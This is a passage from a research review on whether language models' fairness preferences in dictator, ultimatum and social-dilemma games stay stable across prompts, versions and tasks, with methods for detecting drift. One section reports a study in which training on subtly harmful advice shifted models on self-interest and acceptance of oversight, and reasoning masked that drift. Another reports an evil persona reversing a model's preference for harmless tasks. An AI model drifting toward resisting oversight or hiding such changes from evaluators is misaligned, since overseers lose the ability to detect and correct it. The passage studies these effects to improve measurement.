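The Qwen results don't show a consistent effect of generation. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the offer fell by 38 percentage points at 7 to 8 billion parameters but rose by 10 at 14 billion. Qwen3-8B also differed from the 4B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models, which all offered 49% or 50%. Testing only the 8B model would have suggested that the new generation was much less generous.

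Even the 38-point drop depends on the prompt. Under at least one re-rendered prompt, Qwen3-8B offered between 48% and 70% while Qwen2.5-7B still offered 60%, so the two versions differed by at most 12 points.

The three smaller Qwen models changed more drastically as responders. Qwen1.5-7B rejected nearly every offer, Qwen2.5-7B had a threshold of 33, and Qwen3-8B accepted everything. Because the first and last of these models hardly reacted to the size of the offer, they had no real threshold, and the change shouldn't be read as growing leniency. A model's offers also reveal little about how it behaves in other games. Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 10 points in their ultimatum offers, but they cooperated in 7% and 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, respectively. Bin Tareaf concludes that new generations reversed earlier behaviour instead of refining it.

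The GPT and Gemini models in the table offered more with each generation. Their instructions included an argument for offering the minimum, which may just have had less effect on the newer models. The rise also doesn't mean that newer models are more prosocial in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation fell across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. These trends mix generation with model size, because the OpenAI models include the small GPT-5 Mini and Nano, which rarely cooperated, and the later GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4% of the time. Some models had as few as 56 cooperation trials, so for those models a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points.

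A model's size can affect its offers as much as its generation does. Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in the same series, but in the dictator game Scout offered 45% as Player A and the larger Maverick offered 2%. Comparing a small old model with a large new one therefore can't separate the effect of the new training from the effect of size.

### Two Mistral releases and the Phi variants

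Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 are the best available comparison within a generation, because both have 24 billion parameters and Cook and colleagues gave them the same prompts. Their offers vary with the role in similar ways. Both models offer little as advisers, more in the first person and about half as Player A.

The similarity is weaker when measured in points. Moving from adviser to Player A raised the offer by 42.9 points for version 3.1 and 45.5 for version 3.2. The difference is 2.6 points, with a 90% interval from about −1 to 6, so an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points is inconclusive. Moving from adviser to first person raised the offer by 15.1 points for version 3.1 and 23.5 for version 3.2. This difference of 8.4 points, with an interval from about 5 to 12, is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals assume the two regressions are independent and are based on only one basic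 wording per role.

The difference between the versions also depends on the answer format. Asking for a reason raised version 3.1's offers by 6.4 points and lowered version 3.2's by 2.1. With a reason, the estimated offers in the three roles are 7%, 22% and 50% for version 3.1 and 4%, 27% and 49% for version 3.2. The largest gap between the versions is 5 points with a reason and 13 points without one.

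The two versions differ more in the job-search experiment. Describing the decision as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for version 3.1 but by only 0.15 for version 3.2. Versions that behave similarly in one task may therefore differ in another.

Fitted parameters can exaggerate a change between versions. The estimated weight on the dislike of having more than the other player is 1.53 for version 3.1 and 2.32 for version 3.2, but both weights imply an equal split. The data also don't determine either weight precisely. Comparing the offers themselves avoids both problems.

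Phi 4 Reasoning is a specialised variant of Phi 4 with the same 14 billion parameters, so comparing the two shows the effect that further training can have. Their offers differed by less than a point when they played as Player A, but the reasoning variant offered 22 points less as adviser. The adviser prompt states that Player A wants as many points as possible, and Cook and colleagues describe the reasoning variant as better at following instructions, so it may have offered less because it followed the stated objective more closely. That can't be the whole explanation, because its first-person offer was also 18 points lower and the first-person prompt states no objective.

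Another variant, Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, received reinforcement learning as well. Its offers were 35%, 34% and 47%, within about 5 points of Phi 4 Reasoning's in every role. At least in these prompts, the largest change came with the first round of reasoning training.

### Earlier comparisons

Older studies are now mainly of historical interest. Aher and colleagues found that OpenAI's smaller 2022 models were about as likely to accept a low ultimatum offer as a high one, whereas the larger text-davinci-002 accepted high offers more often. These models differed in size as much as in version.

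Two models can make similar offers on average but differ at particular sums. In the data from Polachek and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo offered an average of 25% across the five sums and GPT-4 offered 22%. But GPT-4 offered 21 percentage points less than GPT-3.5 Turbo when the sum was 200 rupees and 10 points more when it was 200,000. The fortnightly personality tests mentioned earlier found stable scores across two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but questionnaire scores are poor evidence about offers.

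### The leading models of late 2026

No published study seems to have retested dictator offers, ultimatum offers or rejection thresholds on successive versions of the leading models. Two benchmarks are similar enough to be mistaken for such a retest.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on bargaining. Its Elo scores depend on how well a model does against its opponents. A new version could gain points by offering less, by better judging which offers the other side will accept, or by making fewer mistakes, and the score doesn't show which. A model could also change its offers considerably without changing its score.

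*BehaviorBench* (2026) includes dictators, proposers and responders, but it scores how accurately a model predicts people's choices. In one of its tests, the average error for dictator choices rose from 19.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.2 with Claude Opus 5, while the error for responder choices fell from 19.0 to 15.6. A model could become better at predicting human rejections without changing which offers it would reject itself.

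### A result that reversed under one dated name

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) makes the most striking claim about an unannounced change, though the experiment doesn't involve bargaining. An AI agent answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step or looking for analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one produced by a fixed baseline strategy, and the agent then used winning strategies more often and losing ones less often.

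Liu trained the agent on text tasks, on visual tasks described in words, and on one kind after the other. The coupling coefficient measures how much the earlier training changed the final strategy weights:

γ = ‖w(A then B) − w(B alone)‖ / ‖w(B alone)‖

Here w is the list of 11 weights, and the double bars denote its length as a vector. A coefficient of 0 means the agent ended with exactly the same weights whether or not it had trained on the other tasks first.

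In May 2026, the average coefficient over eight runs was 1.18 from text to visual tasks and 1.09 in the other direction. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and got 0 in both directions in all eight runs. The difference is far too large to be sampling noise. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update."

The exact zeros are a reason to doubt this. The agent picks its strategies at random, and every verdict changes a weight, so two training runs should end with slightly different weights even if GPT-4o had lost all its preferences. Liu's own test with a random evaluator supports this, because the final weights were clearly unequal. We would expect exact zeros if no verdicts reached the agent and the weights never moved. Failed requests or replies that the software couldn't read could cause this.

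A similar problem occurred in a separate accuracy test in the same study, where the run with GPT-4o as evaluator ended with an accuracy of 0 and no variation between the weights. Liu excluded that result as a data artifact.

Liu's use of a proxy service also weakens the comparison. Liu reached GPT-4o through api2d, which passes requests on to the provider but can fail, return stored replies or send requests to a different model. On 27 June, Liu ran the same dated version through another service, DMXAPI, and the strong coupling returned, with coefficients of 1.25 and 0.95 over five runs. A change to the model by early June would fit this result only if OpenAI had since reversed it or the second service had reached a different copy. A fault in the first service or in the code could explain the results without either assumption.

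Liu calls one of the DMXAPI runs a completed replication on the official API, but the paper also lists the lack of such a replication among its limitations. A silent update remains possible, but a technical fault seems more likely. Inspecting the raw June replies would probably show which explanation is right, as would sending the same prompts through both services and directly to OpenAI on the same day.

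The same mistake could happen in a bargaining study. If a proxy returned empty replies and the software recorded them as offers of 0, a model that had always offered half would appear to have become completely selfish.

More ordinarily, the provider is free to point a name at a different model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An update is an obvious possible explanation, because the name was not tied to a fixed model.

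### Calibrating a test for drift

Kaplan proposes checking a test for drift before trusting its results. The first check is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is due to chance. Published comparisons seldom include this check, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou did in their study of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

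The next check compares models whose training differed by a known amount. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, and then measured how far their answers moved on questions about self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Where it found no change, Kaplan calculated how large a change it could have missed.

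Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers and little from the AI judge that classified them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. A single score for all the traits was also misleading, because most of the change was in a few of them. A fairness check should likewise report dictator offers, ultimatum offers and acceptance rates separately.

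Reasoning hid much of the drift. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. Similarly, a model could keep offering half when it reasons but offer something else when a company turns reasoning off to save money. This is still a hypothesis, because Kaplan tested no bargaining games and induced the drift by training two small models. Provider updates may behave differently.

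### A minimal version check

A useful check on dictator offers needs only a few hundred replies. The researcher fixes the prompts, temperature, reasoning setting, code that parses the replies and equivalence margin before seeing any results from the new version. A margin of 5 points, which Bin Tareaf used for comparisons with people, would be reasonable if smaller changes made no practical difference.

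Both versions then answer every wording several times in fresh sessions, preferably on the same day and in mixed order. The researcher subtracts the old version's average from the new version's for each wording, which cancels any effect the wording has on both. If d is the average of these differences, s is their standard deviation and W is the number of wordings, the 90% interval is

d ± t × s/√W

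where t comes from Student's distribution with W − 1 degrees of freedom. The versions pass the equivalence test if this interval lies within the margin.

As an invented example, suppose repeated offers under one wording have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the true change between versions has a standard deviation of 6 points across wordings. With ten repeats per version, s is √(36 + 20/10 + 20/10), or about 6.3 points. The table shows how precise different designs would be.

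| Wordings | Repeats per wording and version | Total replies | Interval around the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 200 | ± 3.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | ± 3.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 400 | ± 2.4 points |
| 40 | 5 | 400 | ± 1.8 points |

If the average change is 2 points, the first design gives an interval from −1.7 to 5.7 and is inconclusive. With ten times as many repeats, the result is still inconclusive because the interval reaches 5.5. Doubling the number of wordings instead gives an interval from −0.4 to 4.4, so the versions pass.

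Two versions can pass even if offers change under every wording, because increases and decreases can cancel out. Suppose that offers rise by 10 points under 20 wordings and fall by 10 under another 20. With ten repeats, the average change is 0 and the interval is about ±2.7, so the versions pass. The researcher should also report how much the offer changed under a typical wording. One way is to average the squared differences, subtract the part due to noise between repeats (4 in this example) and take the square root, which here correctly gives 10 points.

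Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions but treated each question, with all its paraphrases, as one independent observation. By that standard, 20 paraphrases of one dictator game support a conclusion about that game only. A general claim about sharing money would need several different situations, and the number of situations would replace W in the formula.

Both of Kaplan's checks are easy to adapt. For the null test, the researcher splits the old version's replies to each wording into two batches and compares them using the same analysis. To create a change of known size, the researcher can use Zhang and colleagues' prompts, in which the word "selfish" lowered Llama-3.1-8B's gifts by about 24 points. Replacing one in five neutral replies with a reply to the selfish prompt should lower the average gift by about 4.9 points. If the analysis doesn't detect this drop, it can't be relied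 on to detect a real change of the same size.

Comparing acceptance rates at each offer takes more replies, because a single accept-or-reject answer carries little information when the acceptance rate is near 50%. At that rate, with 100 replies per version, the difference between versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, before accounting for the effect of wording. With 400 replies per version, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. Using that many at each of five offers would take 4,000 replies across both versions, although the researcher can use fewer at offers that the model almost always accepts or rejects.

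When the old version is only available under an alias, the researcher has to collect the baseline before the provider points the alias to a new one. Liu recommends repeating such measurements every month. Twelve independent monthly significance tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in about 46% of years even if nothing changed. False alarms are much less likely if the researcher raises an alarm only when the whole interval lies outside the margin.

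Running a stored open-weight model through the same code each month would expose errors in the code, since that model's results should stay the same. The researcher should also keep every raw reply and count the refusals, empty replies and unreadable answers. If these counts jump in the same month as the average offer, the researcher should rule out a technical fault before concluding that the model's preferences have changed.

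## Whether fairness measured in one task predicts choices in another

A model's offer can be the same under every wording and in every version without predicting the model's choices outside the game, for example if the model simply tends to answer "half".

Psychologists say that a measure has predictive validity if it predicts behaviour that it didn't measure. To test this, a researcher measures a model's fairness in one task, uses the result to predict its choices in another, and checks whether these predictions are more accurate than predictions made without the first measurement.

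### Why an unfair choice may come from poor planning

A failed prediction doesn't prove that the model's preferences differ between the tasks, because its choices also depend on how well it plans. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They had language models play three social dilemmas, which are games where one player's gain can come at the group's expense:

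- In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risk losing some of the tokens they keep unless their joint contributions reach a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much.

Each game lasted one to five rounds, and each player received ten new tokens per round. The language model's partner was a script, and the prompt disclosed the script's rule. Some scripts always made the same choice, while others reacted to the language model, for example by copying its previous move.

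Suppose, in the public goods game, that a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and that the partner copies the player's last move. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes in every round except the last, because each token costs 0.4 now and brings back 0.8 in the next round. A player who puts a quarter of its weight on the partner's payoff but considers only the current round contributes nothing, because the weighted cost of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 exceeds the weighted benefit of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. An observer who saw only the contributions would mistake the second player for the selfish one.

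The preference-behaviour model that Abels and colleagues fitted has one part for values and another for decision-making. The values are the weights in a utility function. If X is the player's own total payoff, Y the partner's payoff and E an environmental outcome that the game reports separately from the tokens, then, apart from a constant that sets the unit,

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − g|X − Y| + eE, with m + |g| + e = 1

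Here m is the weight on money, and a is altruism, the share of that weight that goes to the partner. The weight on inequality, g, is negative for a player who likes inequality, and e is the weight on the environment.

The decision-making part allows for five departures from perfect planning.

| Departure | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Discounting | gives later rounds less weight than the current one |
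| One-step planning | on some decisions, ignores later rounds altogether |
| Imprecision | sometimes picks a slightly worse option, but rarely a much worse one |
| Repetition bias | tends to repeat its last choice, or to avoid it |
| Lapses | occasionally picks any of the eleven possible amounts at random |

The researchers look for sets of values for these parameters that make the language model's observed choices likely. Using varied scenarios helps to tell the explanations apart. For example, poor planning can't explain a low contribution in a one-round game, because there are no later rounds to plan for. Repeating the same scenario shows how much of the behaviour is random. For each game, language model and persona, the researchers ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once.

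Different explanations can fit the same choices about equally well, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate values from decision-making.

### What the instruments predicted without a persona

The language models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, recent open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Besides the games, each model completed 15 elicitation instruments, sets of one-off choices designed to reveal preferences, with 220 decisions in total. Ten instruments came from earlier research, including the slider test and a series of dictator choices between two allocations, and five were new. Some concerned money for a passive recipient and others donations to environmental causes. No recipient could reject an allocation, so the instruments provide no evidence about rejection thresholds.

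Without a persona that specified what to value, all three language models had an altruism of about 0.5 in the instruments, meaning that they valued a token for the other person about as much as one for themselves. In all three games, their altruism was close to 0. The environmental weights were also much higher in the instruments than in the games, while the weight on inequality was close to 0 in both.

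When the environment isn't at stake, these estimates can be converted into Fehr–Schmidt weights. The weight on having more than the other player is a + g/m, and the weight on having less is g/m − a. With g at 0, the weight on having more is about 0.5 according to the instruments and about 0 according to the games. A dictator with a weight of 0.5 is indifferent about how to divide a fixed sum, so the instrument results can't predict how these language models would divide one. They can predict generosity when giving increases the total. In the earlier public goods example, a player who ignores the future should contribute if its altruism is above one third. The instrument estimates therefore predict a full contribution, and the game estimates predict none.

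To find out whether the difference affected play, Abels and colleagues used the estimates from the instruments to predict choices in the final round of each game. All three language models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more than predicted and left their partners with little. Failure to plan over several rounds can't explain these results, because the final round has no later rounds to plan for.

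Other differences between the instruments and the games might explain the gap. The utility function has no term for reciprocity, and some scripted partners contributed little or nothing. A language model that gave less to uncooperative partners would look less altruistic in the games than in the instruments, where the recipient does nothing. The researchers also ran the instruments with low reasoning effort but don't report a reasoning setting for the games. They used only one description of each game, so some of the gap could be a wording effect like those in earlier sections.

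The predictions also include the randomness estimated from the instruments. If no single set of weights fits all 15 instruments well, the misfit is counted as imprecision in the preference-behaviour model, which pulls its predictions towards average outcomes. That could explain some of the unexpectedly high earnings, but not the difference in altruism between 0.5 and 0.

### Prediction from one game to another

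Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, but the language models in this test were given personas. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 short descriptions of what the agent should value, such as its own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality, inequality or the environment. One described an agent that cared about none of these, leaving 23 with a definite target. The researchers fitted all the parameters in one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in another.

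They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that knew the persona's intended priorities. In most cases, the fitted parameters predicted the exact choice at least as accurately as the planner did, and they were always more accurate for choices in the collective-risk dilemma. They were modestly less accurate than the planner for Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse's public goods choices when predicted from the common-pool dilemma. For all three language models, predictions were best when based on choices in the collective-risk dilemma. Predictions were generally best for Gemma and worst for Muse.

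The fitted parameters beat the perfect planner in every comparison of the probability assigned to the language models' actual choices. Beating this planner doesn't require much knowledge of the model being predicted, because the planner assigns almost no probability to anything except its preferred action. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice, so lower is better. A probability of 0.0001 scores 9.2, whereas guessing uniformly among eleven amounts scores 2.4.

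A score that also measures how far the prediction was from the actual amount is a fairer test of the planner, and the fitted parameters scored better than the planner in every comparison on this measure too. They were less successful at predicting the resulting payoffs. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma gave predictions closer to the observed payoffs than the planner's, but those fitted in the common-pool dilemma always gave worse predictions than the planner for the public goods game. The paper plots the scores without listing them, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

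The instruments failed to predict the final rounds of language models without a persona, while the games predicted all rounds of language models with one. Because these tests differ, they don't show that games predict behaviour and instruments don't. The closest to a direct comparison is a test of how well each source's estimates correlated with those from another game, across the same personas. The games did clearly better for the weights on money and the environment. For altruism, the instruments did about as well as the games for Gemma and Qwen, and for inequality they were only slightly behind. The games' advantage is therefore smallest for the two weights most related to fairness.

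### How much persona-prompted agents reveal about the default

The personas clearly changed what the agents did. Across all the weights, the correlation between intended and estimated values was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the instruments. The averages below show that estimated values matched extreme instructions more closely than moderate ones.

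| Weight | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality | 1 (averse) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Inequality | −0.5 (seeking) | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

In the games, agents told to give money a third of the weight behaved almost the same on average as those told to give it half, so the high correlations come partly from the extreme personas. An instruction could also work in one game but not another. The persona told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

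These results show that the method can detect different priorities when a prompt supplies them, but they are weak evidence of what the same language model values without a persona. An agent told to care about equality had an inequality weight near 1, whereas the language model without a persona had one near 0. The personas also make prediction easier, because an agent that follows the same instruction in two games will behave consistently in both even if it has no preferences of its own. Although 24 personas on three language models give 72 agents, there are only three sets of default preferences to study.

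The default was consistent in one respect in this study, with estimated altruism close to 0 in all three games. But agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of choices, and the published transfer scores cover only the personas.

### The slider test and the centipede game

Saponara and colleagues also asked whether their eight language models' results on the slider test explain how the models play the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass a sum that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The first player to take gets 75% of the sum and ends the game, and the other player gets 25%. If neither player takes within six turns, both get nothing in one version of the game and split 280 points equally in the other.

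The researchers detected no relationship between a language model's slider score and its default play in either version. In the human experiment they used for comparison, which had 326 participants across the two versions, people with more prosocial scores cooperated more.

Eight models are too few to establish that no relationship exists. With eight independent cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and if the true correlation were 0.5, the measured one would exceed this only about one time in four. The slider scores also depended on the order of the options, which would weaken any correlation. Three of the models had mostly failed a test of whether they understood the game.

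Passing can also reflect self-interest as well as concern for others. The first player can take 30 points immediately. If they pass, they get 20 if the other player takes, but can take 90 if the other player passes too. A selfish player should therefore pass if they think the other player has more than a one in seven chance of passing. A language model's choice to take immediately may reflect selfishness or a prediction that the other player will be selfish.

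The last turn of the equal-split version avoids this problem because no one moves afterwards. The player can take 180 and leave the other with 60, or pass so that both get 140. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, a player passes if the weight on having more than the other player is above one third. GPT-5.1 always passed on this turn, whereas GPT-5.4, which came out less than six months later, always took from the third turn on. Correlating the slider score with this last decision alone would test fairness better than correlating it with the average length of the game.

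Another result suggests that the slider score and default play are only loosely connected. On average, the language models' slider scores were more prosocial when they predicted a participant's choices than when they made their own, and GPT-5.4's score changed greatly, as mentioned earlier. Yet default play in the centipede game changed little between the two prompts. If the same social preferences determined both, we would expect a large change in the slider score to come with a visible change in play. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a language model could predict that people are generous when they divide points and cautious when they play against someone.

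Imposing a slider profile changed play. Saponara and colleagues told each language model which choices it had made in the slider test, what score these produced and what type of person that score described, and said it must act accordingly. When a model was predicting a participant, they gave it the same information about the participant and said the participant would act accordingly. Their fitted curves for the third turn of the equal-split version give a 70% probability of taking at a score of 8° (individualistic) and 35% at 37° (cooperative). Both scores were common among the human participants.

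This brought the language models closer to human behaviour. The average error fell by 25% in the version that ended with nothing and by 36% in the other. But in the version that ended with nothing, a coin flip at every turn still matched people better than six of the eight models did. The experiment shows that language models can make choices that match a social preference they are given, but not that the score they get without such instructions guides their play. The researchers conclude that the technique doesn't depend on language models having stable social preferences.

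### A stability test from the study of risk

Evidence about other economic preferences is useful here mainly for its methods. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated how twelve language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, weigh an investment's return against its risk, but didn't measure social preferences. Each model chose between two portfolios by giving a single letter, without reasoning.

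All twelve models were averse to risk, but the estimated strength of their aversion varied by a factor of almost four. A model at the low end would prefer a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% to a safer one with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, while a model at the high end would prefer the safer one.

Before interpreting these estimates, the researchers checked whether the models' choices could come from a stable preference. In tests of ranking, the models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they nearly always preferred A to C.

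The models did much worse when a change should have made no difference. When both options were identical, a model without a position bias would choose each letter half the time. On average, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave one letter about 96% of the probability, and Llama 3.1 8B gave one about 58%. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both original ones changed the relative odds of choosing those two. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn an even choice into one of 85% to 15%.

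Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability is visible only when a model is nearly indifferent between options. If the same holds for fairness, a model could reliably prefer an equal split to a very unequal one while its rejection threshold varied, because the threshold is the point where accepting and rejecting are about equally attractive. A researcher could check this by offering two identical splits under different labels, or by adding a third split that is worse for both players. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether these preferences persist when a model reasons at length or makes other kinds of decisions.

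### From the ultimatum game to a negotiation

No published study seems to have measured a language model's dictator gifts or ultimatum thresholds and then tested whether they predict its behaviour in a realistic negotiation. The dilemmas that Abels and colleagues used are the closest substitute, but the partners in them followed disclosed rules and couldn't bargain.

A rejection threshold gives a precise prediction if the model is told what both sides stand to gain. Suppose it is negotiating for a buyer who values a machine at 1,000, and the seller's cost is 800, so the total gain from a sale is 200. If the model rejects anything below 25% of the sum in the ultimatum game, it should require a gain of at least 50 for the buyer and so refuse a final price above 950. A model that maximized only the buyer's gain would accept any final price below 1,000. Researchers could test the two predictions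 by offering prices such as 960 and 980. The offers have to be final, because a model that can make a counteroffer may reject a good price to try for a better one.

In most real negotiations, the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost. If the model believed the cost was 600, the gain would be 400 and the same threshold would imply a limit of 900. Its refusals could then differ from the researcher's prediction even if its fairness preference were the same in both tasks. The researcher would have to state the cost in the prompt or ask the model to estimate it before the negotiation.

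## When a measured profile counts as a property of the model

A fairness profile may be a property of a model even if the model's offers change with the prompt. People also divide money differently in different situations, and few of us would conclude that they have no preferences. How much stability to demand from a model depends on what kind of property a fairness profile is.

### Four interpretations of the same offers

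The simplest interpretation is that the profile is a trait that should appear in every context. A model that values equality would give similar shares whether it plays a game, sets a rent or advises a seller. Mazeika and colleagues made this kind of claim when they argued that language models develop their own value systems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Mazeika and colleagues' evidence included choices in which GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on nationality. The main argument for the trait view is that if one set of values fits a model's choices in many situations, nobody needs a separate explanation for each. Offers that differ between contexts by more than a margin fixed in advance would refute this view.

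The profile could also be a conditional disposition, meaning a stable rule that links contexts to offers, such as "give half of a windfall and a tenth of earned money". *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) makes a similar argument about personality. It draws on Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is a pattern of behaviour across situations instead of one fixed level, and suggests that a language model's shifting personality may resemble human flexibility more than inconsistency. The best argument for this view is that context often changes what is fair. If the view is right, a rule fitted to some contexts should predict offers in new ones better than the model's overall average offer does.

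The profile may instead belong to a character that the prompt evokes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds described chatbots as role-players in a 2023 article in *Nature*, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about preferences. The paper fits a utility function to models' choices between tasks and looks for an internal signal of how favourably a model evaluates a task. This signal was normally lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil persona. One network can therefore produce opposite preferences, which strongly supports the character view. But the same signal seems to have represented both characters' preferences, so part of the mechanism belongs to the model.

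If fairness preferences belong to the character a model plays, characters with different values, such as a greedy one and a generous one, should make different offers, and the same character should make similar offers whichever model plays it. Personas that mention only age or occupation are a poor test of this because they specify hardly any values.

Finally, the profile may reproduce published experiments, as Bin Tareaf suggested for some rejection thresholds. Lin lists recognition of test items from the training data as a threat to validity, and Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call the problem data contamination. This explanation is plausible for bargaining games because economists have described them so often.

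Jung and colleagues point out that newly written versions of their questionnaire items also control for contamination. Rewording is a weaker control in the dictator game, because a model can still recognise the game, so changing the payoffs is a better test. Suppose the dictator has $50 to divide and the recipient already has $30. Giving $10 leaves both with $40, whereas giving the usual half leaves the dictator with $25 and the recipient with $55. A model that gives $10 here, and adjusts correctly when the starting amounts change, is not just repeating the usual split.

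The reproduction view concerns where the answers come from, rather than how they vary, which is the subject of the other three views. People learn how to share from others, so a habit that a model learned from text could still be stable. It would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour only if it did not hold outside the published games.

### Whether people would pass the trait test

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested how much people's gifts depend on the available options. In the standard game, two students each received $5, and the dictator received another $5 and could give away any part of it in 50-cent steps. Other dictators could also take money from the recipient. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

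| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The Fehr–Schmidt function can't explain the fall from 71% to 35%. A dictator whose weight on having more than the other player is above 0.5 gives $2.50, so that both end with $7.50. Being allowed to take $1 doesn't change that choice, because taking would only increase the inequality. The new option should affect only dictators who would otherwise have given nothing, yet about half of those expected to give didn't.

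People didn't become completely selfish, however. Many dictators took less than they could, and 66% of those with earned money neither gave nor took anything. List suggests that the options change which social norm applies, though he calls this interpretation speculative. On this reading, giving nothing looks entirely selfish when dictators can only give, but moderate when they can also take.

If a fairness preference had to produce the same gift in all four versions of List's experiment, the standard would rule out such preferences in the students who took part as well as in models. Generosity could still be a trait in a weaker sense if generous people give more than others in every version, even though everyone gives less in some versions. List's experiment can't test this because each student took part in only one version. Researchers could test it on a set of models by checking whether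 the most generous models remain so when the game also lets them take money.

Even by the standard of the human results, some kinds of instability count against a model. Adding an option to take money changes the decision being made, but listing "reject" before "accept" does not. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which reversing the answer options had little or no effect on people's questionnaire answers. A model whose answers change when the options are reversed is therefore less stable than people in this respect, even though people's choices aren't fully invariant either.

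### When a rule can explain anything

The conditional view has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model gives 50% under one prompt, 20% under another and 35% under a third. The rule "give 50, 20 and 35 under these prompts" fits perfectly, but a similar rule would fit any three numbers. If a researcher can attribute every shift to context after seeing it, no result could count as instability, so the claim that the model follows a stable rule can't be tested.

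The remedy is to apply the earlier advice about stakes to every kind of change. Before collecting data, the researcher lists which changes should affect the offer, and in which direction, and which should not. For instance, the researcher might expect offers to fall when the dictator has earned the money but to stay within 5 points when the players have new names.

Some changes will be hard to classify. Khan and colleagues asked models to take the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach and compare job applicants' cover letters. They assumed that these roles shouldn't lead to different views, but the ratings changed significantly for three of the six cultural dimensions they studied. One could object that a career coach and a hiring manager look for different things. But Khan and colleagues state their assumption, so a critic can dispute it directly.

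The researcher then fits a rule to some contexts and predicts offers in others, much as Dong and colleagues did with wordings. Here the new contexts have to differ in ways that should matter, because a test on mere rewordings would check only whether the offers stay the same. A simple score compares the rule with a prediction that ignores context:

score = 1 − (mean squared error of the rule) / (mean squared error of the model's average offer)

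Suppose that in new contexts the average offer is typically off by 15 points and the rule by 6. The score is then 1 − 6²/15², or 0.84. If random variation between replies accounts for 3 points, even a perfect rule could score only 1 − 3²/15², or 0.96. The list of three offers would get no credit, because it doesn't predict the offer for a fourth prompt.

### A rule that predicts people's gifts

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), made predictions of this kind for people. In the standard version of their game, the dictator started with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the "bully" version, both started with $5 and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Both versions allowed the same eleven final divisions.

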